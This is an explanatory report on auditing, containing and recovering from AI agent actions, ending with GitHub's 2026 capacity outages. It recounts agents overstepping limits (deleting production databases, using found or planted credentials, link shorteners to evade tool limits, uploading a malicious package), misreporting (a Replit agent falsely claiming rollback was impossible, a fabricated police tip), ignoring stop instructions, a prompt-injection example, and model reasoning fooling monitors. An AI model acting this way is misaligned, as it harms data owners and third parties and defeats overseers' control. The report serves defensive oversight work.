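Suppose the researcher approves the missing folder and finds a week later that a file in it has changed. She needs to know whether she or the agent changed it and, if the agent did, for which task. Existing logs often don't show this. Sharma and Shah's *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that ordinary monitoring tracks resources such as processor and network use. Someone investigating an agent instead needs to trace a decision through the agent's observations, its proposed action, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result.

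### What a complete record contains

| Part of the record | What ordinary logs usually keep | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The name of the account | Whether the person or an agent was using it |
| Agent and version | At most, the name of a program | The model, the harness and their settings |
| Task | Nothing | The user's request and an identifier for it |
| Input before the step | Nothing | The pages, files and messages the model had read |
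| Tool call | The request that reached a service; commands only if someone turned that on | The rule that allowed the call |
| Credential | The account, and sometimes which key or token it used | The task for which the agent needed it |
| Effect | A change within the same system | Effects on other systems |

The next table applies this to the failing-test example on a machine without agent-specific controls. The times and numbers are invented.

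| Event | Ordinary log | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the issue | 14:02, the developer's account read issue 482 | 14:02, agent 9 read issue 482 during task 71, "fix the failing test", which the developer had started; copy of the text saved |
| The agent installs the package | 14:05, the machine downloaded a package | 14:05, agent 9 ran the install command during task 71; the package's name first appeared in issue 482 |
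| The script steals the access token | Nothing | 14:05, a process started by the install command read the token and contacted an unknown server |
| The agent opens the pull request | 14:11, the developer's account opened pull request 510 | 14:11, agent 9 opened pull request 510 during task 71, using the developer's access token |

With the complete record, an investigator could quickly trace the package to the stranger's issue, cancel the token and look for other tasks that had read the same issue.

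### Logs from the harness and from the platform

Writing all of these entries takes both the harness and the platform. The harness can record the user's request, the text of the issue and the install command, but not what the installation script does once it starts. The operating system can record the script's processes and connections, but it has no information about the task.

The harness's log is also weaker evidence than a platform's. The harness often shares an account with the agent's commands, so a malicious script may be able to edit or delete the log, while a platform can store its log where the agent cannot access it. Sharma and Shah therefore count the audit system, but not the language model, among the components that the whole system has to trust.

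A harness can protect its log by sending each entry to another machine immediately. It can also link the entries with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes if the text does. Each entry's hash covers the previous one:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If a copy of the latest hash is stored elsewhere, anyone checking the log can detect a change to an old entry because every later hash stops matching. The hashes can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it or that the harness recorded everything.

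Investigators then have to match the two sets of logs. Timestamps are unreliable for this when an agent runs several tasks at once, so both sets need to include the same task identifier. If the platform puts that identifier in the agent's credential, the agent can't change it without making the credential invalid.

### What the existing mechanisms prove

| Mechanism | What it proves | Who could alter or fake it |
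|---|---|---|
| Author's name on a commit | Nothing by itself | Anyone who creates a commit |
| Signature on a commit | Someone with access to a private key signed this exact commit | Anyone who can use the key |
| Cloud audit log | The service received a request with a particular credential | The provider; the customer's administrators can turn off or delete some logs |
| Actions Data Stream (planned) | GitHub ran a particular job | GitHub, and whoever manages the storage that receives the data |
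| OpenTelemetry trace | Nothing by itself | The harness, and code that can change its settings or output |
| Signed build attestation | A particular workflow signed a file and named the commit behind it | Code that can use the workflow's signing identity |

Git, the version control system behind GitHub and GitLab, takes the author's name and email address from a setting that anyone can change. A signature is much harder to forge, but if a coding agent runs on a developer's machine and can use her signing key, GitHub will mark its commits as verified under her name.

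Some agents identify themselves in their commits. Copilot's cloud agent commits under its own name and lists the developer who assigned the task as a co-author. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author, but the line is ordinary text, and a user can delete it or turn the feature off. Studies that count agents' contributions, such as Ghaleb's, presumably miss unmarked work.

Cloud audit logs can name both the agent and the user if the agent presents a delegated token and the service records both names. Even then, the log may omit the agent's action. By default, AWS's CloudTrail records management operations but not reads of individual files in storage, and Google Cloud leaves most of its data-access logs off. If an injected instruction made an agent read confidential files, a customer with these defaults might find no record of those reads.

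When an agent runs on a user's own computer, a company first has to discover that it is there. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that its Agent 365 service could find and manage agents on Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw. Microsoft planned to add others, including Claude Code and the command-line version of Copilot.

GitHub has let companies stream their audit logs to outside storage since January 2022 (GitHub, *Audit log streaming is generally available*, 2022). Those logs cover account activity and Git events such as pushes, but not what happens inside a build job. The Actions Data Stream would add which workflows and jobs ran and which actions they used. GitHub plans to send this data in near real time to a customer's storage on AWS or Azure, so code in a job could not erase data already delivered.

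GitHub's March 2026 roadmap aimed for a public preview of the data stream by late September and general availability by late December. GitHub does not appear to have released it yet. The first version would also be of limited use for agents, because it would show that a job ran but not the commands the agent chose within it. GitHub plans to add network activity later and lists monitoring of individual processes and files as a longer-term goal. The planned egress firewall would also log network activity.

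GitHub already offers some customers a more detailed record of its own agent. In July 2026, it announced that it was opening Copilot's session data to Enterprise Cloud customers whose companies manage their user accounts, according to ainauten's summary, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*. The data covers every Copilot product, including the cloud agent, but not another company's agent in the same repository.

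OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, offers a common format for recording what agents from different makers do. It represents a task as a trace, made up of timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for running an agent, calling a model and using a tool, with fields for details such as the agent's name. A company can therefore search the traces of several agents with the same software. The conventions were still in development at the start of 2026, so field names could change between versions. The standard also relies on the harness to report its actions accurately.

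A build attestation is a signed statement about where a piece of software came from. On GitHub, it works as follows:

1. The job asks GitHub for a token that identifies its repository, workflow and commit.
2. A certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts for a few minutes.
3. The job calculates a hash of the finished file and signs a statement containing it.
4. A user who downloads the file can check that the hash matches and that the expected workflow signed the statement.

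A build attestation connects a release to a commit, which an investigator can use to find the pull request and perhaps the agent. It doesn't show that the software is safe. The malicious versions of Ultralytics, for example, came from the project's own release workflow, so they could have carried a genuine attestation. An investigator could still have used it to compare the package with the commit and find code that was never in the source. If the signing step runs in the same job as untrusted code, that code may be able to sign its own file. Projects can prevent this by signing in a separate workflow.

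### A model's explanation of its own actions

Even a complete record shows only that the agent read the issue before it installed the package. To find out whether the issue caused the installation, an investigator might ask the model or read the reasoning it wrote before acting. A log can prove that the model generated the answer or the reasoning, but not that either one describes what determined the action.

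Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' own statements in July 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. They often wrote that the systems they found were simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked because they believed this. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

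Anthropic tested the explanation on the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and 15 systems had installed it. Researchers edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from different points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

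A model's stated reasons can still be informative. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its assumption about authorisation seems to have influenced its behaviour.

An investigator could run a similar experiment in the failing-test case by restarting the agent just after it read the issue, with and without the stranger's sentence about the helper package. If the agent installed the package in 17 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 1 of 20 without it, the sentence would clearly be a cause. The experiment requires the saved text, the settings and the same version of the model, which the vendor may have retired.

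Misleading explanations also affect automated monitoring. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour. Companies that automate their review of agent logs should therefore check the recorded actions separately from the model's commentary.

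### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A harness can record an action in full without anyone noticing the action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.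 The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

Anthropic's test logs recorded the run that night, and the police website stored the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police found it only after Anthropic told them. The form had no name on it, so the police would have had little reason to connect the tip with Anthropic even if they had read it. A signed request like those Web Bot Auth provides could have identified the company, but only if Anthropic signed its test traffic and the site checked signatures.

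Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, after it had finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay occurred before Anthropic found the tip.

Anthropic had meanwhile been checking other logs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes automated monitors that searched recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from the sandbox and errors in its configuration. This search was unlikely to find the tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and submitting a form is not an escape. A simple list of every form submitted during the tests might have revealed the tip much sooner.

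Two other cases in the October report show how a receiving system's log can be misleading. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. If the server logged only the token, those requests would have looked like ordinary use of the map. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. A log of requested addresses would show only the shortening service unless the tool also recorded where each link led.

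Afterwards, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some tests offline, stopped others and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tools, so the result is little evidence that they would block different ones.

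Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic holds the logs. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure.

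### Searching and storing fuller logs

Few published figures show how well investigators can find an agent's actions afterwards. In the largest search, Anthropic initially checked about 141,000 transcripts for its investigation of the break-ins and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts in which agents also had internet access. It found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts in August for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

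Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This process found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known incidents is a weak test of how many unknown ones the process would miss. METR's investigation should be a better check, because Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

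Storing this much text need not be expensive. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 20,000 characters to the text the model receives. The harness sends the whole text again at every step, so a log of every request would contain

20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 16.4 million characters.

If an agent's log saved the full text at each step, 1,000 tasks a day would produce about 16.4 GB. Saving only the new text at each step would reduce that to about 0.8 GB, or 800,000 bytes per task. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, a year's logs would cost about $120 a month to keep with the full text and $6 with only the new text. Services that make logs searchable charge considerably more.

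Privacy is a more serious problem. A complete log of the complaints agent would contain every complaint it read, and a log of a coding agent could include private code or a password from a configuration file. An attacker who broke into the log would get all of this. The logs also record what employees asked their agents to do, and some employers will be tempted to use them to monitor staff. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore leave out the text of prompts and answers by default, but without that text, nobody could trace the helper package to the stranger's issue.

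A company can reduce the risk by storing the full text separately from the list of actions, letting fewer people read it and deleting it sooner. Sharma and Shah recommend keeping evidence of deletions, so an investigator can tell a routine deletion from a missing entry.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. By default, GitHub keeps build logs for 90 days and Google Cloud keeps many of its logs for 30. Anthropic found the police tip after 72 days and the January break-in after about seven months, so the records of the break-in would have been gone under either default.

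## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Once a log shows that an agent is doing damage, someone has to stop it and repair what it changed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) studied 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm and found that 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agents were carrying out their assigned tasks but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test system that shared a database with the live site. Defences against prompt injection do not help in these cases because there is no injected instruction to detect.

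### Agents that did damage with valid permissions

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, a development platform. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. The agent had production credentials, and Replit did not separate development work from live data. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025).

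Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case offline. They asked agents to fix a bug in a project whose tests used the production database, and current models wiped its data in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the data survived all 15 runs. The experiment supports the view that the shared database was the cause and suggests that newer models would still make the mistake, but it cannot show what happened inside Replit.

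In February 2026, a coding agent was moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure when it ran `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes the cloud resources recorded in a file. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the production database on AWS and its automated snapshots. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the data was recovered a day later from a snapshot AWS support held internally. AWS already offered a setting that blocks the deletion of a database, which the customer could have turned on.

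PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar loss in April. Its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could delete anything.

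He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups. Tom's Hardware dates the news to 27 April.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but it deleted volumes immediately when the request came through its programming interface (API). Eleven days before the incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the API, and a Railway employee replied that the delay did not apply there (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). After PocketOS, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups. Abdelwahab adds, in a post for Railway titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that tokens with narrower permissions were available,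 but the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

Agents have caused other losses since. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that lead to another location (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

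Some reports of agents deleting data are wrong. In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied that an agent had deleted an edited television series and, after an investigation, blamed human error (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

Amazon also disputes the best-known report of an agent disrupting a service. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AWS coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after deciding to delete and recreate a system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper found that AWS's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes.

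Amazon attributes the outage to user error, namely a misconfigured role. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It says the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is false. The Decoder notes that Amazon also told reporters the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. A person using the same role could have caused the same outage, but Amazon's account doesn't rule out that Kiro made the change. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which would have been a useful barrier whether a person or Kiro made the change.

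### Which controls come with the platform

Six controls could have prevented or limited this damage, and for each of them the customer has to do some of the work.

| Control | What platforms supply | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | Separate databases at Replit and separate environments at Railway | Keep production credentials away from agents that do test work |
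| Approval before an irreversible step | Prompts in most harnesses; required reviewers in some pipelines | Decide which actions need approval and block ways around it |
| Delayed deletion | A 48-hour delay at Railway | Notice the deletion in time |
| Snapshots and backups | Backup tools, and sometimes copies that the provider keeps for itself | Schedule backups, store a copy out of the agent's reach and practise restoring it |
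| Credential revocation | A way to disable an identity or cancel a token | Find every credential the agent used or could have copied |
| Process termination | A way to end a process, job or session | Find the work it started elsewhere |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) noted in August that the evidence for its containment practices came from incident reports and individual organisations, with no controlled comparison. In November, Kaya and colleagues published experiments on some of these controls. They used scripts to apply 22 typical mistakes to four database systems. They also gave six small language models tasks with hidden hazards in nine systems. Larger models might make fewer mistakes, but a given command would have the same effects.

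The experiments show that separation between databases on a single server can be weak. Valkey, a data store, can hold several numbered databases, and every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in permanent loss, a command meant to empty staging emptied production instead. In another 15, the agent used a command that empties every database on the server.

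Narrow permissions gave only limited protection. Restricting access as the vendors advised usually stopped agents from dropping whole tables but still let them delete rows. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, two widely used databases, this left the loss of original rows almost unchanged. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent got around the restrictions by reading and using an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted in a table, mostly after the database had refused a request. The PocketOS agent did much the same, so a company should remove production credentials from any place a test agent can read.

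### Human approval and its limits

A system can require a person to approve each deletion, but people often turn such prompts off or stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. The reports cover only cases in which files were damaged, so they do not show how often people approve commands without reading them.

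Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Two of their agents later deleted tables from production databases. The tables were temporary and the deletions were authorised, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

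Developers who turn off approval prompts may still be paying attention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting may suit work on code that version control can restore, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds.

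*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for fewer, better-placed approvals. It compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth and is used to clicking "Approve". The chance of catching a harmful action is roughly

share of harmful actions sent for review × share of requests the reviewer reads carefully.

In a hypothetical example, one system sends every harmful action for review, along with hundreds of harmless ones. If the reviewer reads only 20% of the requests carefully, they catch about 20% of the harmful actions. If a more selective system sends only 80% of the harmful actions, but the reviewer reads 90% of the requests carefully, they catch 72%. The selective system still misses the 20% of harmful actions it never sends, however carefully the reviewer reads. It is therefore best to use a fixed rule to require approval for the worst actions,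 such as deleting a production database, and a classifier only for less serious ones.

Wang and colleagues found that requiring user confirmation prevented all harm in their tests of defences. But they ran the replications offline, presumably without a tired person answering the prompts, so the result shows what confirmation can achieve when the user answers correctly.

Users also need the right information to answer approval prompts well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. At PocketOS, a prompt with the agent's actual command would have shown a long volume number, but not that the volume held the live database. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*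 (2026) tests rules based on everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting, which users may find easier to judge than commands.

The same information can help the agent. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would wipe the production database. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 2% of runs. With an equally long note that did not mention the hazard, the five models they tested still caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs. But a person or program has to recognise the hazard first.

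Approval should also be enforced where the action takes effect. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* noted that agents look for another route after a refusal, and an agent with a powerful token can bypass the harness's approval prompts by calling an API directly. Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to a person's phone. Railway says its own built-in agent submits all destructive changes for review. However, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that this agent had deleted a database volume when asked only to analyse a connection error.

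### Delayed deletion and backups

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake, even if nobody reviewed the action. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss quickly. But if an agent deleted a little-used database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay would end at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that deletes or overwrites rows inside the database.

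Backups cover these cases. In the scripted part of the study by Kaya and colleagues, the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered all the protected data the mistakes had destroyed. But restoring data may not undo every other change. On MySQL and its close relative MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes created survived the restore.

Default settings also affect whether an agent's damage can be undone. Apache Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before someone empties or drops a table, and the agents caused no permanent data loss on it in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused permanent data loss in 15% of trials. The MySQL figure probably overstates the risk on a real server, because the researchers had cleared the change log that might have allowed recovery.

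Agents can also destroy backups. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to remove everything the application did not use, and the list of what to keep omitted the copy. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS lost backups along with their databases, and both recovered recent data only from copies that their agents could not reach. A customer can keep such a copy in a separate account for which the agent has no credential.

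On Railway, customers have to create backups themselves or set a schedule. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days (*Backups*). If an agent damages records and nobody notices for two weeks, the daily backups from before the damage will be gone. A customer who also scheduled weekly backups could restore an older copy, but would then have to recover the two to three weeks of work done since.

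Lemkin's experience shows that operators should not rely on the agent to tell them what can be recovered. In at least 20% of the trials where agents caused damage, they left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

### What remains after a stop command

A dependable way to stop an agent has to come from the harness or the platform, because a typed instruction to stop is only more text for the model to read. Crane recounts a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

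The operating system can end a process immediately, but programs it started may keep running, and a supervising service may restart the agent. Suppose the complaints agent can now also email customers and request refunds. At 10:00, the manager notices that the agent is offering customers twice the correct refund and presses stop, and the platform ends the agent's process at once.

| What remains | Why it outlasts the process | What someone has to do |
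|---|---|---|
| An access token valid until 10:40 | The refund service checks only the signature and expiry time | Block the agent at the refund service, or wait |
| Refunds queued for midnight | The payment system's scheduler holds them | Cancel them in the queue |
| A translation agent that it called | It has its own process and token | Stop it and withdraw its access |
| A saved note with the wrong refund rule | The next run will read it | Correct or delete the note |
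| Thirty emails to customers | They are in other people's inboxes | Send corrections, and perhaps honour the offers |

The manager should therefore do more than end the process:

1. Turn off whatever could start the agent again, such as a schedule or a supervising service.
2. Disable the agent's identity and those of any agents it started, so that they cannot obtain new tokens.
3. Block existing tokens at the services that accept them, starting with those that can move money or delete data.
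4. Cancel queued jobs and end any remaining processes.
5. Use the logs to list the outside effects and correct each one.

Each step depends on separate identities and good records. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing platform where an agent submits jobs to a shared pool under its user's identity. This makes every job traceable to a person, but after the agent is stopped, the identity alone would not show which queued jobs came from the agent and which from the user.

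Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also cause damage. Some databases automatically undo an unfinished group of changes, but others may keep part of a change to a table's structure. Dehghantanha proposes measuring the time to contain an attack. The complaints agent would be contained only when no token, job or second agent could still act for it, which could be well after 10:00.

### Who can stop a model mid-task

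Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down an AI model mid-task. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) compares a model to a company insider, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control even without malice. He thinks companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start, including by keeping the controls on its access and actions outside the model.

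Chrome users can pause or stop the browser's agent, and Windows users with the preview agent workspace can take over from an agent or withdraw its access. People with write access can cancel a GitHub Actions run. These controls stop the work in one browser, session or run, but they do not recall a message the agent has sent or cancel a job it has started on another service.

Microsoft's Entra lets administrators disable every agent made from one template, even if the user is asleep or has not noticed a problem, but tokens already issued may keep working. Google's Agent Gateway could cut off an attached agent's web traffic faster because it checks each request, so it would presumably reject the next one after an administrator withdrew access.

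None of these products offers a single command that stops the agent and its sub-agents, revokes its tokens and cancels its queued work across different companies' services. A company has to assemble that procedure itself and should practise it before an incident. Even a perfect stop command works only if someone notices the problem in time. It could keep the complaints agent from sending hundreds more emails, but protection against a nine-second deletion has to be in place beforehand.

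## Whether platforms can carry the traffic agents create

Stopping an agent or revoking its token requires a working platform. On 17 August 2026, GitHub's login checks failed for much of the day, so a company might have been unable to cancel a misbehaving agent's run there.

### The outage of 17 August 2026

The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, although the company's later availability report gives 7 hours and 35 minutes. It began at 13:40 UTC on a Monday, which is mid-morning on the US east coast. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes GitHub's first technical account, which describes a chain of failures:

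1. Traffic through a data centre in the central United States reached a new peak.
2. A sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network connections, reached its limit on simultaneous requests.
3. Automatic scaling should have added capacity, but its policy watched the load on the main service and ignored the sidecar's limit.
4. The overload spread to the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. Four of them reached their limit on network connections.
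5. Many services checked logins through those load balancers, so authentication slowed or failed for pull requests, Actions, Copilot and others.
6. Software retried its failed requests, which added to the load. A bug in the code editor VS Code turned one failed request for a Copilot token into many. Requests to the token service rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000.

Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* that, at the worst point, 56% of requests to GitHub failed. About 29,000 organisations saw errors, across a total of roughly 4.8 million requests. That total presumably excludes most retries, since the token service alone would have received that many requests in little more than a minute at its peak.

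Engineers moved traffic to another region and, at 16:36 UTC, stopped the load-balancing software on the four overloaded machines. Most services recovered immediately. The token service did not fully recover until 21:02, according to the newsletter Main Branch, so the retries accounted for more than half of the outage. GitHub couldn't repair every copy of VS Code during the emergency, so it blocked the token requests and gradually let them back in.

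Two other outages that month also began with a system close to its limit. The table is based on GitHub's August availability report (2026).

| Date | Duration | What ran out of capacity | What slowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 10 hours 42 minutes | Actions services, when a routine update briefly took some copies offline | Runners kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already withdrawn |
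| 17 August | 7 hours 35 minutes | A sidecar, then the load balancers | Retries, mainly from VS Code |
| 26 August | 2 hours 50 minutes | A database behind Actions, after a burst of events at the daily peak | Limits on incoming work that were too loose at first |

### Growth in commits

GitHub's monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. If that pace held for a year, they would grow by a factor of

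(2.9 ÷ 1.4)^(12 ÷ 4) ≈ 8.9.

This growth, about 20% a month, would bring monthly commits to nearly 26 billion by August 2027. CyberInsider reports that GitHub planned in 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold and later raised the target to thirtyfold. If the load on its systems grew as fast as commits, a thirtyfold increase would be enough for about 19 months.

Growth over a full year was slower. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The September count probably uses a different definition from the August one, because otherwise commits would have increased two and a half times in a month. The ninefold rate is therefore better treated as a measure of that summer's growth in demand than as a forecast.

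Other activity grew less than commits did. In April, GitHub was merging 90 million pull requests a month and gaining 20 million new repositories, according to *Ninety Million Pull Requests*. By August, it was merging about 130 million pull requests a month and gaining 24 million repositories. The number of commits per merged pull request rose from about 16 to about 22. Agents that save their work after each small step could cause this increase, but so could people who start more work than they finish.

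### What GitHub has said about agents' share

In its post about the August outage, GitHub attributed the pressure on its systems to growth but did not mention agents. However, in its May availability report, GitHub (2026) had written that AI-assisted and agentic work was driving much of the increase in traffic. According to its annual report, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), agents accounted for over 40% of new pull requests in September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub treats this figure as a minimum because it counts only agents it can detect.

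Agents' share of pull requests is a poor measure of their share of the load, because an agent may download a repository and run its tests dozens of times before opening one pull request, or without ever opening one. GitHub has not published agents' share of commits, Actions jobs or network requests, and it has not said that agents caused the peak on 17 August. Agents probably account for much of the growth that left GitHub short of capacity. But the misconfigured scaling policy and the VS Code bug were ordinary engineering faults, and the same amount of traffic from people would also have exposed them.

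### How agents load a platform differently from people

A developer normally works on one change at a time but can run several agents at once. Suppose a company has 200 developers who each push code five times a day, and each push starts five pipeline jobs. The company then runs 5,000 jobs a day. If every developer also runs four agents that each push ten times a day, the total rises to 45,000 jobs without the company hiring anyone.

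Agents can also retry more than people do after an error. A person who sees an error page usually retries once or twice and then does something else. With an agent, the model may repeat a failed command, the harness may repeat the tool call, and the program that the tool runs may repeat its network request. If each of these three layers makes up to four attempts, a single action can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to a platform that is already struggling to handle its traffic.

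Late information can also cause unnecessary retries. On 20 August, a database failure delayed the status and results of Copilot cloud agent tasks at at least 54 organisations, although the tasks finished. A program that treated a missing result as a failure could have started the same task again, adding load and perhaps making the same change twice. Smith quotes the analyst Mitch Ashley, who advises companies to have their own way of checking an agent's status.

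GitHub's traffic still follows its users' working week, although agents could spread their traffic more evenly by working through the night. GitHub's chart of completed Actions runs dips every week, even as the peaks rise from no more than about 30 million early in 2026 to about 115 million in August. *Is GitHub Cooked?*, an outside tally of GitHub's incidents since 2016, found that only 6% fell on a weekend. Most of that period predates coding agents, and engineers also make fewer changes at weekends, but the daily peak on 26 August shows that working hours still matter. Companies could relieve some of the pressure by scheduling routine agent work, such as updating dependencies, at night.

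### Shedding load instead of collapsing

Some engineers think GitHub's emphasis on capacity misses the main problem. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a comment by Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google handles overload. He argues that no system has infinite capacity and some part of a large one will always be overloaded, so GitHub's main fault was collapsing when demand exceeded capacity. He says an overloaded component should reject the least important requests, and the software that sent them should slow down and not retry. If one customer causes the overload, he adds, other customers shouldn't notice.

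This criticism is convincing, especially for a service whose commits doubled in four months. At that rate, engineers are unlikely to find every limit before traffic reaches it. Hochstein also explains in *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (2026) that a team needs to have a control for reducing traffic in place before an emergency, because it can't easily build one during an outage. GitHub had such a control on 26 August, but its limits were about 10% too high to protect the database. Engineers then had to raise them slowly for almost an hour and a half so that returning traffic didn't overload the database again.

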